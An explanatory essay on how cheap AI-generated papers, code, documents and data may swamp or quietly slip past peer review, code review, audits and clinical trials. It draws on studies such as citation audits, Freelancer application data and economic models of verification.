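# Which institutional checks AI could overwhelm or slip past: peer review, code review, financial audits and clinical trials

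## What the four checks do and what they take for granted

Peer review, code review, financial audits and clinical trials all exist to catch error and fraud before other people rely on a piece of work, but they miss some of it. During final consistency checks for its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found more than 100 papers that had passed peer review despite citing nonexistent works. Software flagged the suspect references, and senior organisers then confirmed that the works did not exist.

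Peer review, code review, financial audits and clinical trials are institutional checks, which are routine procedures in which someone other than the producer examines work before others rely on it. All four developed when producing a paper, a program, an invoice or a patient's record took hours or months of effort, and they rest on two assumptions that nobody had much reason to write down.

One is the throughput assumption, that work arrives no faster than people can examine it. For example, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives each action editor (the person who steers a submission through review) a default quota of 12 papers a year. Quotas of that size work as long as submissions grow roughly in step with editors, and for most of the history of publishing, the labour of writing kept submissions to that pace. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming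 Institutions* describes many systems that relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit volume. Its first example is Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. Research has the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts a careful review at several hours of an expert's time, which is several times what it now costs to produce a result with AI agents. A check is saturated when more work arrives than it can examine at its intended depth, so a journal may be saturated even if it still sends every author a decision.

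The detectability assumption is that serious errors and fakes leave signs a competent person will notice. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, frames it as a correlation: institutions could treat competent-looking output as a sign of real competence because the two usually went together. References invented by AI weaken that correlation. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. In an interview with the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz explained that citation errors used to be careless mistakes, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding, in citing a real article. The references that AI invents have correct formatting, a fitting topic, a believable date and the names of real, well-known researchers in the field. After a chatbot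 helped polish a commentary, Topaz checked every reference in it and still missed a fabricated source, which a journal editor then queried. If the editor had missed it too, the result would have been a quiet bypass, in which faulty work passes a check that appears to be working normally.

Both premises depend on work being hard to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this difficulty worked as a rough filter on unreliable research, since even a plausible paper took expertise, labour and time. It kept the number of papers down, and it meant that anyone faking a paper without visible flaws had to know nearly as much as someone writing an honest one. Still, one premise can fail while the other holds. Clarkesworld's editors received a flood of stories but could, as far as they could tell, recognise them as machine-made, while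 ACL had a manageable number of papers, with references that looked fine.

### The four checks

In peer review, a few researchers from the same field read a manuscript, and an editor or conference chair decides largely on their reports. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the decision depends on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Ma points out that reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure, but to judge its validity they must find each claim, locate its evidence, work out unstated assumptions and check whether the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers work from the manuscript, and they rarely rerun an experiment, see the raw data or look up every reference. A pass means that a few experts found the case convincing as written, but people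 outside the field tend to take it as a sign that the result is true, and they act on it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls a 2020 paper on the drug hydroxychloroquine, built on data that nobody could verify. Because of that paper, the World Health Organization suspended its own testing of the drug in a large trial, and the retraction came only afterwards.

In code review, an engineer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before it joins the main code. At Google, another engineer checks that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase also has to approve it. Reviewers read the diff (the lines added and removed), look at whether tests cover the change, and read the bug report or request that prompted it. They do not normally reread the rest of the program, so they can miss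 damage elsewhere. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a change can break other modules that depend on the changed code without this showing in the diff. Once the change is in, other engineers build on it, assuming that someone understood it.

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's annual accounts. The auditors test samples of transactions and balances and ask for the invoices, contracts and bank statements behind them. They also get some evidence directly from third parties. For example, a bank may tell the auditor what the company holds there, which is called an external confirmation. Auditors seldom try to establish whether a document is genuine, which is mostly a specialist's job. A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter to the people who use them. Investors often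 take it to mean that there is no fraud.

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people under a plan that the researchers fix in advance. Unlike the other three checks, it is often run by the company or university that hopes for a good result, and several other groups scrutinize it. An ethics committee reviews the plan. Monitors, usually paid by the sponsor, compare the reported data with medical records at the trial sites. If the sponsor wants approval for a drug, a regulator reviews the evidence and inspects some of the sites. A trial of an old drug that isn't part of an application may get little scrutiny beyond the ethics committee and a journal's reviewers. Those reviewers, and the doctors who later write treatment guidelines, mostly work from the published summary. They seldom see individual participant data, the row-by-row records of each person in the trial, and almost nobody outside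 the trial meets a patient. Once a positive result is published, doctors use it as grounds for treating people.

In all four checks, the checker mostly examines a stand-in for the thing being checked: a manuscript instead of months of laboratory work, an invoice instead of a delivery, or a table of averages instead of several hundred patients. The checks would be too expensive otherwise. But the stand-ins consist of prose, code, documents and tables, which AI systems are good at making.

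### How a check fails

A check can receive more work than it can handle, it can pass what it should stop, or the people who run it can loosen or skip it to relieve the pressure.

Being swamped is the most visible of these. Naito reasons that if incoming work needs more reviewer time than is available, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and the chance of catching an error falls either way. Staff usually know it is happening because queues lengthen, editors complain and, in an extreme case such as Clarkesworld's, submissions close for a while.

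Quiet bypass can go on for years without anyone knowing because, as Naito points out, institutions see and respond to only the errors they catch. If a journal catches and rejects ten fake papers in a year, its records will be the same whether it published no fakes or five hundred. If it catches only four the following year, fakes may have become rarer or harder to detect.

So someone has to check again later with a different tool, as ACL did with its software and Topaz's team did for the biomedical literature. Topaz told 林 that, at the time of the audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted. By Topaz's account, ordinary peer review had no step for catching such references, so the reviewers had not exactly neglected their job. A false reference shows that nobody, including the author, successfully checked that source, but it does not make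 the paper's findings false.

References are also unusually easy to audit, because a cited work either exists or does not, and large databases of titles help to settle which. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references for this reason. There is no comparable catalogue of blood pressure readings or suppliers' invoices. The known cases therefore lean towards the fakes that are easiest to test after the fact. The absence of forged data and invoices from the record is thus only weak evidence that they are rare, though it does not suggest that they are common.

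Loosening is harder to identify because it often looks like good management. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company after its technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled from its early-2025 level, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, with automated review making up much of the difference. The company did not pause to let its reviewers catch up. Reverts, the changes that engineers later undo, did not jump. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though not against slower damage that reverts would miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar drift in open-source AI projects, with less human review where there are more signs of automation,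 although its gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a reason to expect more of this. As automation gets cheaper and expert checking does not, a firm that waits for the checkers gives up growing savings, so it is tempted to use the work unverified and let hidden risks accumulate. Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

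Loosening a check can hide saturation. Dropping a step clears the queue, but any faulty work that the step would have stopped now gets through unnoticed. Dropping it may also do no harm, either because the step caught very little or because software catches the same mistakes. Institutions need to know what the step used to catch to tell whether dropping it did harm, and few have kept such records.

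### What AI systems can now produce

As of late 2026, AI systems can write whole research papers, large programs, and realistic documents and datasets, at little cost per item. Ma cites an early sign of this from AI Scientist-v2, a system that does research from start to finish without human help. Its makers reported that one of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, but human researchers still have to meet those standards. In software, such use of AI is already routine. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an "AI-authored" label by April 2026.

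The evidence on documents is more anecdotal, and some of it comes from interested parties. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported in June that AI had become the most common way to fake a receipt for an expense claim, ahead of templates from disreputable websites. Two months later Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, relayed a warning about AI-made documents in mortgage lending. Experian sells fraud detection to lenders, so its fraud chief has a reason to sound alarmed. Expense claims and mortgage files are not audits, but they involve the same kinds of documents. A spreadsheet of invented patients, with believable ages, doses and dropouts, is also no harder for AI to make than a believable receipt.

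People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows. Some think the main danger is volume, because AI will produce more work than humans can check. Others worry more about errors that look right, which checkers can miss even when they keep up with the volume. A third group thinks institutions will adapt, as they did to earlier surges in volume and earlier forgeries, and that the old checks caught less than people tend to assume. Parts of this argument have precedents. Spam flooded email long before chatbots, and trading programs outpaced humans on stock exchanges. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or formulaic research papers and sell authorship of them, were writing fakes to get past reviewers well before AI made the writing easy. Newer evidence comes from the four checks themselves and from attempts to hand some of the checking to AI.

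## The view that cheap production will overwhelm human checking

On this view, AI will give human checkers more work than they can read, even if each piece is easy to judge. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the general case in an essay on the blog Schneier on Security that begins with the magazine Clarkesworld. They argue that institutions that relied on writing being hard now fail "because the humans on the receiving end can't keep up."

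Even worthwhile work can overload the people who have to read it, because an honest letter takes as long to read as a fake one. Schneier and Sanders welcome much of the extra work, since AI gives everyone the writing help that richer people could always buy. A scientist who writes in a second language no longer has to pay an editor, and a citizen can put a grievance to a legislator as fluently as a lobbyist can.

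### Courts, legislators and public comments

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and its president, Adam Hatcher, expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Hatcher told barristers that litigants' use of AI was the only reasonable explanation for the increase, and that cases had begun to take longer despite efforts to add capacity. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, report the speech but are less sure about the cause, because new laws and local conditions also change how many people bring claims. If chatbots are responsible, part of the increase may come from people learning about rights they already had.

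Politicians have long taken the effort of writing a letter as a sign that its writer cares about the issue, and there is also a worry that AI removes that effort. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters the same way as human ones, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, to write more like them. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Reply rates differed by 2% overall. GPT-3's letters did about as well as the students' on guns, health and education, and slightly worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

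Legislators' offices mostly failed to distinguish the machine's emails from the students', which they would need to do to hold back a flood of machine-written emails. The experiment could not show how a flood would affect the offices, because each legislator received only four or five emails.

In 2017, before such language models were available, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received 21.7 million comments on its plans for net neutrality. One campaign generated more than 8 million of them, and a college student on the other side generated 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to detect. Kreps and Kriner point out that a language model can word every comment differently.

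### The arithmetic of fixed hours

Suppose submissions to a journal rise to k times their old number while its reviewers' total hours stay the same. The journal can give each submission 1/k of the review time it used to get, or it can keep reviews at full length and review only 1/k of the submissions.

An invented journal illustrates the effect on errors. It has 1,200 reviewer hours for 200 submissions, or six hours each. One submission in ten has a serious flaw, and each hour of reading has an 18% chance of finding that flaw if the reviewer has not already found it. A six-hour review therefore catches about 70% of flawed papers. If submissions triple and reviewer hours stay the same, each paper gets two hours, and reviewers catch about 33% of the flawed ones.

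| | Before | After, with shorter reviews | After, reviewing 200 chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Hours per review | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Flawed papers caught | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Flawed papers passed | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| Sound papers turned away unread | 0 | 0 | 360 |

With shorter reviews, tripling submissions lets through nearly seven times as many flawed papers, because more flawed papers arrive and each review catches fewer flaws. The increase would be smaller if reviewers found most flaws in the first hour, and larger if the extra papers were worse than the old ones. If the journal instead chooses papers by lot, no more flawed papers get through than before, but it turns away 360 sound ones.

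*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) calculates how much a quick skim of everything can help when there is time to check only a few items properly. If a share p of items is worth checking, each random check finds a useful one with probability p, though no editor would really choose at random. Skimming K items and fully checking the B that look best can raise that hit rate by an amount proportional to √(JK/B), where J measures how much the skim reveals. Skimming four times as many items can therefore double the increase, even if the skim is poor. That makes volume less of a burden for someone looking for a few good items in a large pile. However, the increase is much smaller unless a few items stand out sharply from the rest, and the analysis assumes that nobody writes submissions to please the skimmer.

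*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of who wrote it. Checking is worth the time only when the author's record is middling, because a paper by someone with a poor record is unlikely to be worth the effort and one by someone with an excellent record is probably right anyway. As writing gets cheaper, papers multiply while the number that readers can check stays fixed, so the share they check falls towards zero. The range of authors worth checking narrows from both sides, until readers ignore newcomers and trust established authors without checking their work.

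In Kuhle's illustration, a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good. When writing takes no effort, readers believe authors with at least a two-in-three chance of being right and ignore the rest. The model may overstate how long such trust would last, because it treats reputations as fixed, so nobody loses standing by publishing careless work. But reputation already sways reviewers. In an experiment Kuhle cites, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, against 65% when it carried only a junior co-author's name.

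### When effort stops being a signal

Limited hours matter less if checkers can tell which submissions deserve them. Checkers can look for a costly signal, a feature that weak or dishonest submitters find hard to produce. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, with education as the main example. Suppose that a job is worth $100 to whoever gets it, and that writing a tailored application costs a good worker $60 of effort and a weak worker $140. Only the good worker will write one, so the employer can safely hire people who send tailored applications. If AI cuts both costs to $1, everyone will send one, and the applications will no longer help the employer choose, even if they are better written than before.

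Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found something close to this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the particular job, and click records to estimate how long people had spent on it. Even before ChatGPT, people spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each application.

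Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored applications, and hired workers who had sent tailored applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. An application one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as a bid $26 lower. By 2024 the advantage had shrunk to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time.

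The number of applications also rose, from an average of 29 per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that the number employers seriously considered rose less, from about 12 per job to 17.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating the earlier market without the signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those shifts in the real market. The simulated employers lost almost nothing, because they paid lower wages for the weaker workers. In the real market, the job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of what it had been, although AI may also have made weak coders better at the work. So this market lost much of a useful signal and kept functioning. It helps that a client finds out fairly soon whether a website works, whereas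 someone who relies on a published result may not find out for years whether it is sound.

### Achim's verification bottleneck

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) applies the theory of costly signals to peer review and finds that making papers easier to produce can do harm even if the number of researchers never grows.

In the model, researchers know how good their projects are, but the editor can see only a submission's scope, roughly how ambitious and extensive it is. A larger scope takes more effort to produce, adds to what the paper might contribute and gives reviewers more to check. The editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope, and tries to establish as much knowledge as possible in the hours available. Reviewers are volunteers who offer more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

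Researchers in the model want scrutiny, because it turns a claim into an accepted result. If the editor could see quality, every hour would go where it established the most. Since the editor cannot, weaker researchers may inflate their papers to get the treatment meant for strong ones. They refrain only as long as

*gain from the strong papers' treatment ≤ cost of producing the extra scope.*

Suppose a weak researcher would gain 4 units from having a paper treated like a strong one, but adding the extra scope that strong papers have takes effort equivalent to 5 units. The researcher is better off not imitating strong papers. If AI cuts the effort to 2 units, imitating them becomes worthwhile.

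The editor can respond by demanding still more scope from strong researchers, which gives reviewers more to read, or by making imitation less rewarding, which means reviewing strong papers less closely than they deserve and weak ones more closely. Either way, reviewers' time establishes less. Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap between the treatment of strong and weak papers eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

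Achim shows that even a clever editor cannot get around this. Once drafting is easy enough, the only temptation that still constrains the editor is weak researchers' temptation to imitate strong ones. The best possible policy at a later date, when drafting is easier still, would also have worked a little earlier, when imitation was harder and tempted weak researchers less. The editor could therefore have established at least as much knowledge at the earlier date with the same hours. From that point on, making drafting easier can never raise the amount of verified knowledge, and it may lower it.

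Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours, because each hour achieves less. Suppose that a 10% cut in reviewing hours reduces verified knowledge by about 5%, and that the burden of giving another hour rises steadily with the hours already given. By Achim's formula, the reviewers' withdrawal makes the original loss a third larger. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a related feedback loop in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, and note that journals with unpaid reviewers cannot raise wages when reviewers run short.

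The decline in Achim's model begins only past some threshold. Before that, easier drafting can help, because researchers can write up some worthwhile projects that would otherwise have taken too much effort. Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies, so we cannot use the model to determine whether any journal has reached it. The decline can also level off if the editor stops trying to distinguish between researchers and treats them all alike. To show that it continues indefinitely, Achim adds a condition, roughly that replacing depth of review with breadth of project saves reviewers more time when the researcher is better. Since easier drafting saves researchers effort, society could be better off overall even while verified knowledge falls.

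The result also depends on AI making drafting almost effortless without changing how long a review takes. It further requires that extremely broad papers take unlimited time to check, and that better researchers be more willing than weaker ones to trade review depth for scope. The most questionable assumption is that every researcher's reward is the knowledge that review establishes, minus the effort of drafting, so nobody in the model gains from publishing something false. This leaves out paper mills, whose customers want the publication and would prefer no scrutiny.

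### What would reverse the decline

If the editor can see quality, Achim's result reverses, and easier drafting never reduces verified knowledge. Partial information, such as evidence about a project's methods that the editor gets before assigning reviewers, also helps, but only if researchers cannot manipulate it. That rules out anything AI can produce easily.

Better checking tools let reviewers verify more in the same time. In Achim's model, they increase the amount of verified knowledge however much effort drafting takes, but a single improvement does not necessarily stop the later decline. According to Kuhle, if AI reduces the time needed for a check by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing, readers go back to checking both newcomers and established authors, and in one scenario they end up checking every paper.

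Ma doubts that checking will win such a race, because a better writing system lets one person produce many more papers, while checkers must still apply a better checking system to each paper in turn. This argument is less persuasive where software can do most of the checking. A program that looks for nonexistent references, like the one ACL used, can run on every submission, although people still had to confirm what ACL's program flagged.

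Fees could replace the effort that AI has removed, but in Achim's model they must rise with a paper's scope. A flat fee may deter some submissions, but it doesn't discourage imitation because it is the same for a modest paper and an inflated one. Real fees are typically flat, and most journals have none. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a fee, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. Because rejected papers move on to other journals, Fourie's model implies that a fee reduces total reviewing time only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

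Another option is to limit how many papers each author may submit, which forces authors to pick their best. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, derives a condition under which quotas give reviewers papers at least as good, on average, as submission fees would. A quota holds back a researcher who has had an unusually productive year, but a fee high enough to cut the reviewing load by the same amount can price some authors out.

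Achim also considers letting researchers pay for the reviewer time they use. Easier drafting then benefits society, provided that the money buys careful reviewing, which paying by the hour does not guarantee. Auditors already charge for their time, and software companies pay the engineers who review code. Both fields can buy more hours when work piles up, so the assumption that reviewing hours are fixed fits them less well than it fits journals.

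### Why buying more hours may not be enough

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, gives a reason to doubt that money alone will solve the problem. The model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

*expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.*

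The middle term, the wait to learn whether something worked, varies enormously. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, whereas an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was sound. Experienced people can shorten the wait by judging how something is likely to turn out, but if experience raises their wages more than their speed, hiring them makes each check more expensive. In the model, AI's work adds to useful output only where it is cheap to produce and affordable to verify.

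Experience is also slow to build. People learn to check work partly by doing that kind of work themselves, so a firm that gives its junior tasks to AI trains fewer of the people who would later check the AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "missing junior loop". They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their argument, but it does not show that experienced checkers have become scarcer or worse.

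The model's conclusion that verification stays scarce also depends partly on how it defines verification. Once a machine can do some piece of checking, such as running an automatic test on a program, the model counts that work as ordinary production. Verification then includes only the checking that machines cannot yet do, so it is hardly surprising that it stays scarce. How much of that work will be left, and whether people will have time for it, depends on how fast machines learn to check and cannot be settled by definition.

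## The view that errors which look right are the greater danger

Extra reviewing hours help only if reviewers recognise a faulty paper when they read it, and people who hold the second view doubt that they will. They consider a flood of submissions the lesser danger, because people notice it and respond, as Clarkesworld's editors did. When faulty work passes review unnoticed, nobody responds, and others go on to rely on it.

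*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking that people still need to do before they can rely on a claim. The debt starts to build up only when someone uses the unchecked claim as a basis for something else. A researcher can explore an AI's suggestion without risk. The suggestion may be true, but if it shapes an experiment before anyone has checked it, and the experiment supports a further claim, an error in the suggestion can undermine everything after it, and each step makes the error harder to trace.

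### Surface cues and what they now mean

Checkers rarely have time to test everything, so they use surface cues such as fluent prose, tidy layout or plausible numbers to judge quality. An editor who sees a muddled abstract and mislabelled figures may suspect that the experiments were careless too. That inference was never safe, but it used to be better than guessing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) uses the phrase "polished mediocrity" to describe how AI agents make these cues less reliable. A hasty study with thin results now comes with the same confident prose and clean figures as a good one.

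Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured what happened to one cue, sophisticated writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dated January 2018 to June 2024, from three archives covering the natural sciences, computer science, the social sciences and other fields. To estimate which papers involved AI, they had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the wording of the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if enough of its wording resembled the rewrites.

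The researchers scored writing complexity with the Flesch reading ease formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This part of the study covered more than 260,000 manuscripts.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted manuscripts in all three archives. Kusumegi and colleagues still found this reversal when they controlled for field and month of posting, and when they used other measures of style, such as promotional language. They also found it among 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, with reviewers' scores as the outcome instead of publication.

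An editor can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a good sign without knowing how the author produced it. Kusumegi and colleagues go further and conclude that complex AI writing often disguises weak research. But both of their measures of quality come from reviewers' own decisions. If reviewers marked down the elaborate AI-assisted papers, the writing can't have hidden the weaknesses from them very well. The study is much better evidence that sophisticated prose stopped indicating good research than that it fooled reviewers. Reviewers may also have disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot's, whatever they thought of the research. And Kusumegi and colleagues ran the detector only on abstracts, where it probably missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily.

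AI help is not in itself a sign of weak work. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 69,209 health informatics papers. The AI-assisted papers were cited early on at least as much as other papers, and the journals they appeared in had, on average, higher impact factors than those that published other papers from the same period. But all of these papers had already been published, and citations measure attention more than accuracy.

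Dense prose was also becoming more common for other reasons. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Their average Flesch score fell from 37.7 in the 1990s to 18.6 in 2026 (lower scores mean harder text), and some of the changes in wording began before chatbots. Kusumegi's data end in mid-2024, and the split between assisted and unassisted papers has become less useful since then. An August 2026 paper is titled *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

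### What a spot check can find

Many checks cover only part of the work, as when an auditor tests a sample of transactions. Suppose that a company's accounts contain N entries, of which e are wrong, and an auditor checks n at random. Each wrong entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of catching at least one is about

*1 − (1 − n/N)^e.*

If the auditor checks 60 of 1,000 entries, each error has a 94% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of ten errors is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, so the auditor has a 46% chance of catching at least one. With three errors, that chance falls to 17%.

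These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample, but the auditor may miss errors that look right. The last column of the table shows what happens if the auditor recognises only one error in three.

| Wrong entries among 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one, recognising all | Chance of catching at least one, recognising one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 18% |
| 3 | 17% | 6% |
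| 1 | 6% | 2% |

Real checkers do better than this by looking where they expect trouble. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why this works for human errors. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, make more when tired, and often admit when they don't know something, so one mistake in calculus is a reason to check the rest of the calculus. They argue that AI errors are spread more evenly and are stated as confidently as correct answers. If so, a checker who finds one error learns less about where to look for the next. They wrote about the models of early 2025, and noted that some AI errors are more human-like than they first appear.

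Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how much a reader should trust a document that has passed a partial check. In their example, half the documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. A checker tests five claims at random and passes the document if all five are true. When each document has 10 claims, the faulty ones pass 22% of the time, and a document that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. When each document has 80 claims and the faulty ones still contain two false claims, the faulty ones pass 88% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that a document is sound from 50% to only 53%. To raise that chance to 80%, the checker would have to test 40 of the 80 claims.

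Checks of this kind are least informative when a document is mostly right and contains a few hidden errors. If false claims instead make up a fifth of every faulty document, an 80-claim document that passes still has a 76% chance of being sound. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by simulation, using factual claims labelled as supported or unsupported by the evidence. The simulated checker picked claims at random and never misjudged one, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about human checkers.

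Their assumption that half the documents are sound to begin with also matters. If 95% are sound to begin with, a pass at 80 claims raises that only to about 95.6%. The check is then almost useless, but with so few faulty documents this may not matter much unless the remaining errors are very harmful.

### When close inspection stops paying

Checkers may also decide that looking closely is not worth the cost. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, imagines an evaluator, such as an editor or a buyer, who receives both work that took someone years of learning and cheap AI output that resembles it. The evaluator inspects only if

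*reliability of inspection × difference in value ≥ cost of inspection.*

Suppose careful work is worth $600, low-effort work is worth $100, and an inspection costs $150. If inspection has a reliability of 0.4, on a scale where 1 means it always distinguishes the two, inspection is worth $200, so the evaluator inspects. If AI output becomes harder to distinguish and reliability falls to 0.2, inspection is worth only $100, so the evaluator stops inspecting.

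After that, everyone receives the average value. If half the work is careful, the average is $350, and anyone whose careful work costs $400 to produce loses money and eventually gives up. The average then falls further, which can drive out people with lower costs.

Cao sorts fields into four stages according to how far checking has eroded:

1. In clinical medicine, mistakes are so costly that doctors still review what AI drafts.
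2. In law, checking survives because courts punish lawyers who file invented citations.
3. In academic publishing and in some reporting of software security flaws, there is more work than people can afford to check.
4. On video and music platforms, rewards depend on clicks and viewing time, regardless of how anyone made the work.

The spiral follows from Cao's assumptions, which include that long human learning makes work more valuable and that people stop producing it when the average reward no longer covers their costs. Cao acknowledges that subsidies, reputation or love of the work could keep them going. The four stages are a way of arranging examples from different fields rather than a result of the model, and Cao does not trace any one field through all four. The third stage supports the first view at least as much as the second, because the trouble there comes largely from volume.

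Cao's inspector is also trying to find out how someone made the work, which is a separate question from whether it is correct. A sound paper written mostly by AI would still count as the low-effort kind. Cao says the ordering would be in doubt if experts could routinely tell the two kinds apart at an affordable cost.

### When proxies replace the truth

Authors can also learn what reviewers look at and work on that instead of on being right. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses the word "proxy" for a low-effort sign of quality, such as a small gain on a standard test, a completed checklist or an appearance of technical depth. It cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist. Authors could game the assistant with made-up justifications.

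In their model, reviewers verify a share q of the time and otherwise judge by proxies, which give the paper's true value plus a random error. When claims arrive faster than reviewers can verify them, q falls, so this argument also begins with volume. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

*1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)²r),*

where r is the variance of the proxy errors divided by the variance of true quality among papers. If r is 5, reviewers who verify half the time produce scores with a correlation of 0.67 with the truth. If they verify a tenth of the time, it is 0.44. Strictly, this formula blends verification and proxies in every score. If reviewers instead verified some papers fully and judged the rest by proxies, which is how You and colleagues put the assumption in words, the correlations would be lower, at 0.53 and 0.43.

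Authors in the model divide their time between careful work, which makes a paper more likely to be right, and polishing, which makes it look right. Suppose the first hour of careful work adds 3 points to a paper's score, with later hours adding less, and an hour of polishing adds 4 points if reviewers don't verify the paper and nothing if they do. If reviewers verify half the time, polishing adds 2 points an hour on average, and authors do at least some careful work. If reviewers verify a tenth of the time, it adds 3.6 points, and authors who care only about scores do no careful work.

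This can happen while a journal still looks healthy. If r is only 0.2, scores correlate at 0.93 with true quality even when reviewers verify a tenth of the time. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's prestige reflects how well it could verify claims in the past and does not protect it.

They prove that, in their model of authors' rewards, careful effort falls as verification gets rarer. They assume that verification always reveals the truth and that authors want only high scores, and the basic model has no penalty for getting caught. They also call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if claims and AI polish grow exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed. Whether capacity will stay fixed is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorem. It would count against the model if a field had noisy proxies and many more claims than it could verify, but its scores kept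 tracking the truth.

### How anyone could tell

Undetected errors are hard to count, but researchers can plant errors and see who finds them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors this way. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The test took place in medicine, where Cao considers checking intact. But the simulation was small, and because the doctors saw only AI drafts, it does not show whether they would have caught the same errors in a colleague's writing.

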